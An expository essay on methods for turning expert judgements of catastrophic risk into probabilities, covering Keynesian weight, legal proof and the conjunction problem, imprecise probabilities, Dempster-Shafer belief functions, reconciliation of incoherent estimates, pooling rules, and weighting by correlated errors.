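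In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that many probabilities have no numerical value. He thought that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely, less likely or as likely as no rain. In other cases we can rank probabilities without measuring them. A thunderstorm makes it less likely that a walker will get home alive, but not by any definite amount. Some people similarly think that nuclear deterrence is too complex for numerical probabilities. An expert who says only that a danger has grown may be ranking probabilities without measuring them, and the analyst can still use that ranking as a comparison in the linear program described earlier.

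Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence, which is how much relevant evidence there is. If one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls and another contains them in unknown proportions, most people would give an even chance of drawing white from either, but we know much more about the first urn. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) traces the idea into Keynes's later economics, where he warned that by "very uncertain" he didn't mean "very improbable". Similarly, an expert who finds a danger alarming because so little is known about it isn't necessarily saying that it is likely. Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical importance, because he found it hard to think of a clear case where it should affect a decision.

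The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further in 1977 by proposing a different kind of probability for legal and scientific reasoning. His *inductive probability* grades a claim by how well it has stood up to relevant tests. It isn't additive, so the grades of a claim and its denial needn't add up to a fixed total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, Cohen objected that ordinary probability seems to create evidence out of ignorance. A rumour that a suspect spent the night in a bar is weak evidence that he did, but it isn't strong evidence that he didn't. Yet under ordinary probability, if the rumour makes it only 10 percent likely that he was there, it must be 90 percent likely that he wasn't.

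Probability theorists answer that the 90 percent mostly reflects what we believed before hearing the rumour. They measure the support the rumour adds with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the rumour if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio slightly above 1 means the rumour slightly supports the claim and counts slightly against its denial, which is what Cohen wanted.

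In Cohen's system, two claims together are as well supported as the weaker of them. A six-stage argument for a catastrophe would therefore be as well supported as its weakest stage, regardless of its length. But if each stage has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the catastrophe happens only 53 percent of the time. An analyst who wants to know how often to expect it can't use Cohen's grades of support.

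### Two elements at 60 percent

Cohen's best-known argument comes from civil trials, where a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not. Suppose the claim has two elements, that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If they are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true is only 0.36. Yet a court that finds each element proved normally finds for the plaintiff. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, count this *conjunction problem* among the difficulties to overcome in building a general probabilistic model of legal evidence.

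The statistician Philip Dawid replied in 1987 that the problem disappears if we measure the support that evidence gives instead of the final probability. Suppose each element had a probability of 0.5 before the trial. Raising it to 0.6 multiplies its odds by 1.5. The probability of both rises from 0.25 to 0.36, which multiplies their odds by about 1.7. The evidence therefore supports the two together more strongly than it supports either alone. But Rafal Urbaniak has shown that evidence can also support the two together less strongly than it supports one of them. If it multiplies the odds of one element by 10 and those of the other by 1.1, it multiplies the odds of both by only 2.7.

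Dawid's reply also leaves the 0.36 unchanged. If courts found for every such plaintiff, they would be wrong 64 percent of the time. But the reply suggests that an expert who sees a strong case for danger might mean that the evidence has greatly raised the odds from a low starting point. An analyst can combine such a judgement with other probabilities only by multiplying the prior odds by it, not by treating it as the probability of the danger.

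Others think courts should judge the case as a whole. Pardo and Allen (2007) describe legal proof as a search for the best explanation of the evidence. In their theory of *relative plausibility*, a civil court compares the plaintiff's account with the defendant's and finds for the more plausible one. The court does not assign probabilities to the elements of the claim or multiply them.

Schwartz and Sober say that relative plausibility doesn't avoid the problem. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that the problem affects both plausibility and probabilistic theories, but doesn't seriously threaten the accuracy of either. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds relative plausibility attractive as a description of what courts do, but consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In Edward Cheng's probabilistic version, the court compares the plaintiff's account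 with each alternative separately. Here the plaintiff wins, because their account has a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for each way that exactly one element could be true and 0.16 for neither. Urbaniak objects that the alternatives together still have a probability of 0.64.

The elements of a real claim are often dependent, so multiplying their probabilities may give the wrong figure. If two elements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and it is 0.36 only if they are independent. A judge who puts the whole claim at 0.55 may have noticed a connection between the elements that their separate probabilities don't include.

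English judges have disagreed about whether to do such calculations at all. *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) describes a case in which a judge had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. A lawyer asked him to decide first whether anyone had turned it off, and then who. For illustration, the judge supposed a 55 percent chance that someone had, and, if so, a 60 percent chance that a student nurse had done it by accident and a 40 percent chance that the mother had done it. Under the lawyer's approach, the court would treat the first finding as certain and then blame the nurse. But the overall probability that the nurse did it is 0.55 × 0.6, or 33 percent, and the probability that the mother did it is 22 percent. The most likely explanation, at 45 percent, is that nobody turned it off.

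In 2018 the Court of Appeal criticised a similar use of percentages in another case. It relied on an earlier judgment that warned of "pseudo-mathematics" and asked judges for an overall assessment of the evidence. The reasoning was that a past event either happened or didn't, so nobody can properly give it a 25 percent chance. Hunt and Mostyn answer that such probabilities are degrees of belief. Mostyn was defending his own reasoning, since he was the judge in the oxygen case. But the case supports him, because deciding the questions one at a time would have missed the most likely explanation. The court's objection doesn't apply to a future catastrophe anyway, because the earlier judgment accepted percentages for future events.

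Relative plausibility is less useful for assessing a catastrophe than for deciding a lawsuit. A court has to choose between two accounts, whereas a government needs to know whether the probability of a catastrophe is nearer 1 percent or 10 percent. At either probability, the more plausible account is that the catastrophe won't happen.

### A probability too vague for one number

An expert who puts a danger at 10 percent would seldom insist that 9 or 12 is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models that represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of one. It compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. An event's *lower* and *upper probability* are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives it.

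The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished two reasons for using a range. The expert may have an exact probability that the questioner has failed to find out, or may have no exact probability to find. Peter Walley, who developed much of the mathematics, made a similar distinction. Mark Kaplan argued that an exact probability based on thin evidence doesn't properly reflect that evidence. This view overlaps with Keynes's. Zappia, in *On Keynes's Treatise on Probability enduring message*, says that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities allow us to treat people as if they had probability ranges. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a measure of weight based on how imprecise a probability is.

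The mathematics already described can combine a range for the whole danger with ranges for its factors. Suppose that nuclear war can begin only through a crisis, that the annual chance of a crisis is between 1 and 3 percent, and that the chance of war in a crisis is between 10 and 50 percent. The annual chance of war is then between 0.1 and 1.5 percent. If an expert's overall range is 1 to 5 percent, the two ranges overlap only between 1 and 1.5 percent. The chance of a crisis must then be at least 2 percent, and the chance of war in a crisis at least 33 percent. These narrower ranges are informative if the original ranges are trustworthy, but if the expert's lower limit is wrong, all the new limits may be wrong.

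The main drawback is that a range that reflects our uncertainty may be too wide to guide a decision. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose we don't know P(X|not A) at all. The overall risk could then be anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, that is between 6.5 and 6.5 million expected deaths, so a limit of 1,000 doesn't tell us whether to switch the collider on. Levi's rule permits any option that at least one member of the committee considers best, which here includes both running the collider and cancelling it. Walley's rule is even more permissive. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in his doctoral thesis, reached largely negative conclusions when he applied them to climate decisions.

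Another drawback is *dilation*, in which learning the answer to a question widens a range whatever the answer is. Suppose an expert puts the chance of war at exactly 5 percent and the chance that a certain government falls at exactly 50 percent, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both happening could then be anything from 0 to 5 percent. Whether the expert learns that the government has fallen or that it hasn't, the chance of war becomes anything from 0 to 10 percent. So the expert knows before hearing the news that it will make a precise judgement vague.

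Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines two ways to avoid this, by changing the rule for learning from evidence or by excluding the sets of distributions that cause it. In the war example, though, the wider range seems correct. The 5 percent was an average over two situations the expert couldn't tell apart, and the expert never knew the chance of war in either. To avoid the wider range, the expert would have to judge how the two events are related.

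### Belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another way to represent ignorance in the 1960s and 1970s, partly in response to problems like the one the rumour illustrates. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends their method for judging the danger of AI.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because we know of only one side with a star. Its *Plausibility* is 4/6, because we have ruled out only two sides. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides we have seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and it closes as we see more sides.

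The analyst records an expert's judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C plus ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). In one study, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05 percent. The sceptics might be 49.95 percent certain that there will be no catastrophe, and the concerned group only 0.15 percent certain, with ignorance making up the rest. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and thinks, based on the groups' actual arguments, that their Beliefs probably differ too.

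The disagreement between the calculation and the expert could have a similar explanation. If the 1 percent is the Belief that the known routes justify and the 10 percent is the Plausibility, the two figures don't conflict, and averaging them would be a mistake. The analyst can find out by asking two further questions that Lohn recommends: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

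To combine the judgements of two independent experts, the analyst multiplies each weight from one expert by each weight from the other. Suppose one expert assigns 15 percent to a catastrophe, the other assigns 20 percent, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 4.2 percent. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance. The table gives Lohn's results for this case and two others.

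| What the rest of each expert's 100 percent means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same 15 and 20 percent can lead to a Belief of 32 percent or 3 percent, depending on how an analyst interprets them, which is a good reason to ask experts what they mean instead of guessing. The formula for converting to a probability has a similar weakness. If an expert has 15 percent certainty of catastrophe and no evidence against it, the formula gives 0.15/0.15, or a probability of 100 percent.

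The 4.2 percent also depends on an unstated starting probability. Bayes' theorem gives 4.2 percent if everyone began at 50 percent, so that both experts' figures count as evidence against the catastrophe. If everyone had begun at 5 percent, the same figures would count as evidence for it, and combining them would give about 46 percent.

Dempster's rule can give strange results when sources conflict. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent certain that a patient has meningitis and 1 percent certain of a brain tumour. Another is 99 percent certain of concussion and 1 percent certain of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule gives it a Belief of 100 percent. Yager's rule gives it 0.01 percent and treats the rest as ignorance. Dempster's rule also gives a more sensible answer if the analyst assumes that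 each doctor may be mistaken.

A more serious problem for AI risk is that both rules require independent sources. Suppose ten experts each have 15 percent certainty of a catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest. If their reasons are independent, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent. But if all ten are relying on the same paper, Belief should stay at 15 percent. Lohn suggests a kind of averaging for experts who have reviewed the same material. Real experts share only some of their evidence, so the analyst has to estimate how dependent they are, much as with the errors of the two advisers.

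Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give paradoxical results and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. For Lohn, the main purpose is to understand and communicate risk better, and accuracy is secondary. Asking the two extra questions helps with this even if the analyst never uses either rule.

### Does betting require a single number?

The betting argument, the main argument that every judgement of danger must come down to one number, shows that the numbers people act on should be coherent, because incoherent prices lead to a sure loss. It doesn't show that people must have exact numbers, because it assumes that each person has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a given ticket. Walley's theory starts instead from the gambles a person would accept, as *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (de Cooman, 2010)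 explains. Someone whose range for a catastrophe is 5 to 20 percent would pay up to $5 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, sell one for $20 or more, and refuse to trade in between. A bettor can't force a loss on this person as long as the person's ranges for different events are consistent with each other.

Many people's choices don't fit exact probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. Those who defend using ranges of probabilities think these choices can be rational because people prefer known odds. Another explanation is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than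 they do, and exact probabilities can account for this suspicion.

A defender of exact probabilities can reply that refusing to trade isn't always possible, since a government must either pay for a defence or go without it. But one choice reveals very little about how likely the government thinks the danger is. In the earlier example, the million-dollar payment showed only that the government put the danger at one in a thousand or more, which is consistent with both 0.2 percent and 20 percent. James Joyce has also argued that behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reveals what someone wants.

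A range of probabilities is harder to defend when someone faces a series of choices. Adam Elga imagines two bets. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with an exact probability for the claim will want at least one of the bets, but someone whose range is 10 to 80 percent may refuse each in turn and miss the guaranteed $5. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, but they would then in effect be conceding that a person's decisions, taken as a whole, should fit some coherent set of probabilities.

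A government that must deal with several dangers over many years therefore has good reason to settle on a number before it acts, even if its experts don't have one. Because that number is partly the government's choice, the government shouldn't later present it as something the experts measured.

Exact probabilities can also represent the weight of evidence, though not in a single figure. If an urn holds equal numbers of white and black balls, drawing a white ball and putting it back leaves the chance of white at one half. In the other urn, whose proportions are unknown, the same draw raises the chance of white from one half to two thirds if every proportion was equally likely beforehand. An analyst can similarly ask an expert how much further study might change their probability of a catastrophe. If the expert says 10 percent now but expects to say either 3 or 30 percent after studying one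 disputed factor for a month, the analyst learns how little evidence the 10 percent is based on and which factor to study first.

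## What do the methods for combining the two assume?

A government that needs a single number can combine an expert's overall figure with a calculated one by several methods. The methods give different answers because they assume different things about the errors in each figure. In the three-factor example, the holistic judgement was 20 percent and the component estimate was 6 percent, calculated by treating the factors as independent. Suppose the analyst now allows for dependence and still gets 6 percent, so that the two figures really do disagree.

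### Reconciling one person's numbers

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare an expert to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit geometry. The surveyor looks for positions that obey geometry and stay close to the measurements. Their *internal approach* assumes that the expert has a coherent set of probabilities in mind but reports each one with some error. The analyst tries to recover the coherent set from those reports.

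The analyst needs the stated probabilities and the typical size of the error in each. The method then adjusts the probabilities to make them coherent, keeping the total of the squared changes as small as possible but allowing larger changes where the errors are larger. For example, one person's estimates for five possible causes of his own death added up to 83 percent. If the errors are equally large, the method adds 3.4 percentage points to each estimate to bring the total to 100 percent.

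The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that people can use probability theory to find out when their beliefs conflict, but not which ones to change. Lindley and colleagues answer that people should make the largest changes to the beliefs they are least sure of. To identify those beliefs, they ask people for a range around each number and treat a wider range as a sign of a larger error.

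The same method can reconcile a direct estimate with one calculated from its parts. In one of their examples, a man gives himself a 35 percent chance of dying of cancer, a 40 percent chance of getting it, and a 70 percent chance of dying of it if he does. Multiplying the last two figures gives a 28 percent chance of dying of cancer. If the errors in his three figures are equally large and unrelated, the variance of the product (the square of its typical error) is about 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 times the variance of the direct figure. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance puts 61 percent of the weight on the product and 39 percent on the direct figure, for a combined estimate of 31 percent.

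The product gets more weight because multiplying by a fraction shrinks an error measured in percentage points. The effect is extreme for rare events. Suppose an expert puts the overall probability of a danger at 10 percent but gives each of its two stages 10 percent, so that the component estimate is 1 percent. If the expert's errors are equally large in percentage points, the component estimate gets 98 percent of the weight and the answer is 1.2 percent. If they are equally large in log-odds instead, the holistic judgement gets about 62 percent of the weight and the answer is 4.3 percent. Lindley and colleagues suggest log-odds for small probabilities, which seems right, since an expert who says 1 percent is unlikely to be wrong by ten points.

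The internal approach can only recover what the expert believes. If the expert has a coherent but mistaken view of the danger, a perfect reconciliation will reproduce the mistake. Levi also pointed out that an expert may have no exact probabilities to recover.

Lindley and colleagues also discuss a philosophical objection. The method allows the expert to be incoherent, but it requires coherent judgements about the expert's errors. If those judgements conflict too, someone has to reconcile them using further judgements, and so on without end. They accept that the analyst has to assume coherence at some point, and think it reasonable to expect more coherence from someone reflecting with pencil and paper than from the same person giving quick answers.

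### Moving to the nearest coherent set

A simpler version doesn't use error sizes. It moves the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Daniel Osherson, Joel Predd and others have developed this idea for panels of forecasters whose probabilities conflict.

In the three-factor example, a holistic judgement of 0.35 is incoherent because the catastrophe requires factor C, which has a probability of 0.3. The nearest coherent set of probabilities, by squared error, puts both the catastrophe and C at 0.325 and leaves the other factors at 0.5 and 0.4. Weighting the squared errors equally assumes that the holistic judgement and the estimate for C are equally reliable. If the holistic judgement had four times the error variance of the estimate for C, both would move to 0.31.

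This adjustment has an advantage, which we can check with the Brier score. The totals below are the sums of the scores for the catastrophe and for C, where lower is better.

| What happens | Total score before | Total score after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither occurs | 0.2125 | 0.21125 |
| C occurs without the catastrophe | 0.6125 | 0.56125 |
| Both occur | 0.9125 | 0.91125 |

The total improves whatever happens, because the coherent sets form a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving from a point outside the shape to the nearest point in it brings us closer to every corner. But the improvement can be tiny, and it is guaranteed only for the total. If the catastrophe happens, lowering its forecast from 0.35 to 0.325 will have made that forecast worse.

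The method also changes nothing when the numbers are coherent. If we know only the three marginals, a holistic judgement of 0.20 is coherent with them, so the method leaves all four numbers unchanged. The analyst still has the 0.20 and the 0.06 and no way to choose between them. If the analyst adds conditional probabilities that multiply to 0.06, the set becomes incoherent and the method adjusts the numbers. The size of each adjustment depends on how we measure distance, and choosing a measure amounts to an assumption about the errors in the numbers.

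### Treating an expert's statement as data

In the *external approach* of Lindley and colleagues, the analyst has their own opinion about the danger and uses Bayes' theorem to update it, treating the expert's statement as evidence. Peter Morris developed this idea in the 1970s. In 1981 Robert Winkler applied it to sources whose information overlaps.

The analyst needs a starting probability and a judgement of how the expert's statements vary with the truth. Suppose a weather forecaster's beliefs, on the log-odds scale, average +1 before rainy days and −1 before dry ones, with a typical spread of 1, and the forecaster reports them with a typical error of 0.5. The analyst starts with a 50 percent chance of rain and hears the forecaster say 82 percent. Using the internal approach, the analyst estimates that the forecaster's real belief is about 80 percent. Using the external approach, the analyst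 raises their own probability of rain to 92 percent, because a forecast that high is much more common before rain than before dry weather.

A forecaster who always said 60 percent before rain and 40 percent before dry weather would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew this pattern could be certain of rain on hearing 60 percent. An expert on catastrophes might also be informative but badly calibrated. The analyst could correct for this only by knowing what the expert tends to say before catastrophes, which nobody can know if there have been none.

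With two judgements, the analyst also has to decide how much the second adds to the first. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, one alarming estimate multiplied the odds by three and raised the probability from 1 to 2.9 percent. If the holistic judgement and the component estimate are each that strong, and are independent given the outcome, together they multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 8.3 percent. If the component estimate only repeats what the expert has already taken into account, the probability stays at 2.9 percent.

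### Averaging the two

Most people who combine two forecasts use an average, or *pool*, with weights that add up to 1. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities, so with equal weights 20 and 6 percent become 13 percent. When the question has a yes-or-no answer, a *logarithmic pool* averages the log-odds, which gives 11 percent. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses an example where the results are further apart: two experts say 10 and 1 percent, and the linear pool gives 5.5 percent while the logarithmic pool gives 3.2 percent.

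We can justify a linear pool if we think one of the two figures is right but don't know which. The weights are then the chances that each figure is right, and the law of total probability gives the weighted average. A logarithmic pool makes more sense if both figures are imperfect estimates of the same underlying log-odds. In practice, analysts often use one of these averages without asking which assumption fits.

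Linear and logarithmic pools each have a drawback when the danger has several parts. Suppose two experts both put the chance of war at 10 percent. One attributes 9 points to wars that begin with a crisis and 1 point to other wars, and the other does the reverse. A linear pool gives 5 points to each route and keeps the 10 percent. A logarithmic pool over the three possible outcomes (war through a crisis, war without one, and no war) lowers the chance of war to 6.25 percent, although both experts said 10. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, only weighted arithmetic averages avoid this problem. But the same post reports research by Ville Satopää and colleagues in which averaging log-odds was more accurate than some other methods.

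Linear pools, which average experts' probabilities, can treat factors as dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) discuss a possible requirement that combining two people's opinions should preserve the judgements of independence they share. Suppose two experts think that factors A and B are independent. One gives each factor a 10 percent chance, and the other gives each 90 percent. Their probabilities for both factors occurring are 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. The averaged probability of each factor is 50 percent, so independence would imply 25 percent. The extra 16 points aren't necessarily a mistake, because seeing A occur is a reason to trust the expert who gave both factors 90 percent.

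The weights are another assumption. In the book that Scouras edited, Booker recommends giving experts equal weights unless there is a good reason not to. Equal weights are sensible for experts whose records we don't know, but harder to defend for a holistic judgement and a component estimate. The studies of decomposition found that one could be far more accurate than the other, depending on the question.

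### Weighting by error size and shared error

If both figures are imperfect readings of the same log-odds, we can calculate the best weights from the size of their errors and how closely those errors are related. Let s1 be the typical error of the holistic judgement on the log-odds scale, s2 that of the component estimate, and r the correlation between the two errors. If w is the weight on the holistic judgement, the combined figure has an error variance of

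w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2.

The value of w that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

Lindley and colleagues give a more general formula that allows separate errors in the conditional estimates, and it reduces to this one if those errors are perfectly correlated. The calculation assumes that neither figure tends to be too high or too low.

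On the log-odds scale, 20 percent is about −1.39 and 6 percent is about −2.75. An error of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, so a typical error of 1 around 20 percent gives a range of roughly 8 to 40 percent. A typical error of 2 around 6 percent gives a range of roughly 1 to 32 percent.

Suppose the holistic judgement is more accurate, with s1 = 1 and s2 = 2, and the errors are uncorrelated. The holistic judgement then gets a weight of 4/5, and the combined log-odds are 0.8 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × (−2.75), or about −1.66, which is a probability of 16 percent. The table shows how this result changes with the correlation, and when the component estimate is more accurate instead.

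| Correlation of the errors | Holistic judgement more accurate (s1 = 1, s2 = 2) | Component estimate more accurate (s1 = 2, s2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3% |

When s1 = 1 and s2 = 2, the component estimate is the less accurate of the two, and it gets no weight if the correlation r is 0.5. At higher correlations its weight is negative (minus one third at r = 0.8), so the combined estimate lies outside the range between the two judgements.

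A negative weight can make sense when the same source of error affects both estimates, but one more than the other. If two thermometers are in the same cold draught and the more exposed one gives the lower reading, the draught is probably cooling both, and the true temperature is probably higher than either reading. Similarly, if the component estimate is below the holistic judgement, and whatever distorts the component estimate usually distorts the holistic judgement in the same direction but less, the danger is probably above both.

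This reasoning needs reliable values for all three quantities. An analyst who reports 28 percent when the expert says 20 and the calculation gives 6 should be able to show that the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.3, the combined estimate is 18 percent. A cautious analyst might refuse to use negative weights, which would make the estimate 20 percent at any correlation of 0.5 or more. That limit is a precaution against mistaken values of the correlation and doesn't follow from the formula.

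The formula does not use the individual factors once it has the component estimate, so its answer may also conflict with them. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives 35 percent, above the 30 percent limit set by factor C. The analyst would then have to reconsider the estimate for C as well as the overall figure.

When one expert makes both the overall and the component estimates, their errors are likely to be highly correlated. The expert uses the same knowledge for each, forgets the same routes to danger, and may be optimistic or pessimistic about the whole subject. Lindley and colleagues expect people to consider the same factors when they judge an event overall and when they judge it under some condition. Seeing the component estimate before giving an overall figure adds another source of shared error. Two people working separately would share less error, though they may still have read the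 same papers.

Lindley and colleagues thought that correlations generally have little effect on the reconciled probability and mainly affect its precision. In their example, someone judged an energy crisis 70 percent likely directly and 65 percent likely from its parts. Raising the correlations from zero to 0.5 left the answer at 67 percent, but reconciling the two judgements then increased precision by half instead of tripling it. However, the correlations happened to leave the weights unchanged with those inputs, and the two figures were so close that any ordinary average would have fallen between 65 and 70 percent. When the judgements are as far apart as 20 and 6 percent and one is much less accurate, the correlation matters a good deal.

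If one method has a consistent bias, the analyst has to correct it before weighting the two estimates. For example, if component estimates of this kind are usually too low by 1 on the log-odds scale, the 6 percent estimate becomes about 15 percent. If the two methods' errors are unrelated and the holistic judgement is more accurate, the combined estimate is then 19 percent instead of 16.

### Booker's objections to Bayesian integration

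Treating judgements as noisy readings can produce results that look wrong, and Booker describes two. In one, a large body of earlier evidence outweighs a single decisive fact. During the Cuban missile crisis, American military experts had many reasons to support an invasion of Cuba. If they had learned that the Soviet Union had placed tactical nuclear weapons there to repel an invasion, that fact alone should have changed their minds. Booker says a Bayesian combination would still have favoured invading.

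In the other, two sources of about equal strength contradict each other, and the combined result falls between them, at a point neither supports. Her example is a leader who promises war in one speech and peace in the next. Bayes' theorem then gives a result that is half attack and half peace, which she considers indeterminate.

A Bayesian can reply that both faults come from the distributions the analyst chose. In Bayes' theorem, the size of an update depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence, not on the number of facts. Suppose the experts gave odds of 99 to 1 that an invasion wouldn't lead to nuclear war, and the news about the weapons was a thousand times as likely if the invasion would lead to nuclear war as if it wouldn't. The odds become 99 to 1,000, and the chance of avoiding nuclear war falls to 9 percent. One fact outweighs all the earlier evidence because the analyst gave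 it a large enough likelihood ratio.

When two sources conflict, a combined estimate that falls between them usually comes from assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose one source puts a quantity at 10, another puts it at 20, and each has a typical error of 1. With normal distributions, the combined distribution centres on 15 and is narrower than either original, because two moderate errors are more likely than one very large error.

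Lindley's *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983) recommends combining opinions with t-distributions, which look like normal distributions but allow occasional large errors. In the same example, t-distributions with three degrees of freedom (a setting that makes large errors fairly common) produce peaks near 10.3 and 19.7, each almost seven times as high as the middle. Under the combined distribution, one source is now probably right and the other badly wrong. The average is still 15, so an analyst who reports only the average hides the disagreement.

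A result in the middle may be reasonable for the probability of a single event. "Half attack and half peace" means an even chance of an attack, and a government that has heard two equally credible but contradictory speeches should probably prepare for both. Booker gives much the same advice when discussing the leader.

Booker also warns that combining sources risks double counting, whether or not the method is Bayesian. For example, two documents may describe the same historical event, which could then be counted twice. She adds that small amounts of dependence don't cause serious double counting. A Bayesian can account for shared information by including it in the likelihood, as in the choice between multiplying the odds by nine and by three. Bayes' theorem can give the right answer in each of these cases, but only if the analyst knows enough about the sources to choose suitable distributions.

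### Grouping experts who think alike

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, offer a way to avoid counting the same reasoning many times. They say that theirs is the first hierarchical Bayesian model for combining experts' probabilities of one-off events. The analyst sorts experts into groups by the reasons they give. The model is hierarchical because each expert's probability varies around their group's probability, and each group's probability varies around one overall probability, which the model estimates.

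The paper illustrates its model with the chance that a pump will fail in a flood, using invented figures based on a real consultation with experts. Eight experts with similar reasoning give probabilities from 33 to 49 percent, and two with different reasoning give 9 and 11 percent. The ordinary average is 35 percent, but the model gives 30 percent because it treats the eight similar answers as partly repeating each other.

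An analyst could put holistic judgements in one group and component estimates in another, so that eight experts with the same overall impression wouldn't automatically outweigh two careful calculations. But the model assumes that the experts' probabilities centre on the true one, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. Two groups also provide little evidence of how much groups usually differ, so that estimate depends largely on the analyst's prior beliefs. In the pump example, when those beliefs allowed groups and experts to vary widely, the result stayed close to the analyst's starting probability.

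Wilson and colleagues interpret the result as an estimate of what a larger population of such experts would think. This is a more modest claim than an estimate of the danger itself, and it seems right when nobody can check the experts' judgements against outcomes.

They tested the accuracy of a related model for continuous quantities, such as the rate at which a dam leaks. They used 45 earlier studies in which experts had answered questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The model usually did better than a randomly chosen expert and an equal-weight average. Its advantage over a method that weights experts by their past performance was much less certain. They calculated a 66 percent probability that it was better on average. They left the grouping out of this test, and didn't test the accuracy of their model for one-off events.

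### Measuring the errors

To estimate s1, s2 and r, we need cases where experts have given both judgements and we know what the answer should have been. If we only know how much the two judgements differ, we can work out the typical gap between them but not which has the larger error. For example, if the errors are unrelated and have typical sizes of 1 and 2, the typical gap is the same whichever judgement has the larger error, but the combined answer is 16 percent in one case and 8 percent in the other.

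The most direct way to estimate s1, s2 and r would be to ask experts about events whose true frequencies only the researchers know. For each event, the error in a judgement is the difference between the stated log-odds and the log-odds of the true frequency. The spread of each judgement's errors gives s1 and s2, the correlation between the two sets of errors gives r, and the average errors show any consistent bias. Each expert should make the two judgements separately, ideally weeks apart and with half the experts judging the parts first, so that the researchers can see how much one answer influences the other.

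A one-off event is less informative because it either happens or doesn't. With many such events, researchers can use *logistic regression*, which finds the weights on the two log-odds that would best have predicted the outcomes, without requiring separate values for s1, s2 and r. But if the events are rare, researchers need hundreds or thousands of cases to have enough in which the event occurred.

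When there are no outcomes, Lindley and colleagues suggest asking experts about their own errors. An expert could give a range for one number, then give it again supposing the other number is fixed. If the range narrows to 60 percent of its original width, the correlation is 0.8. They suspect this is too hard for most people, and propose asking for upper and lower limits on the correlation instead. These answers describe only how the expert's reports vary around the expert's own beliefs, so they can't reveal a false belief behind both judgements, which is the shared error that matters most for a catastrophe.

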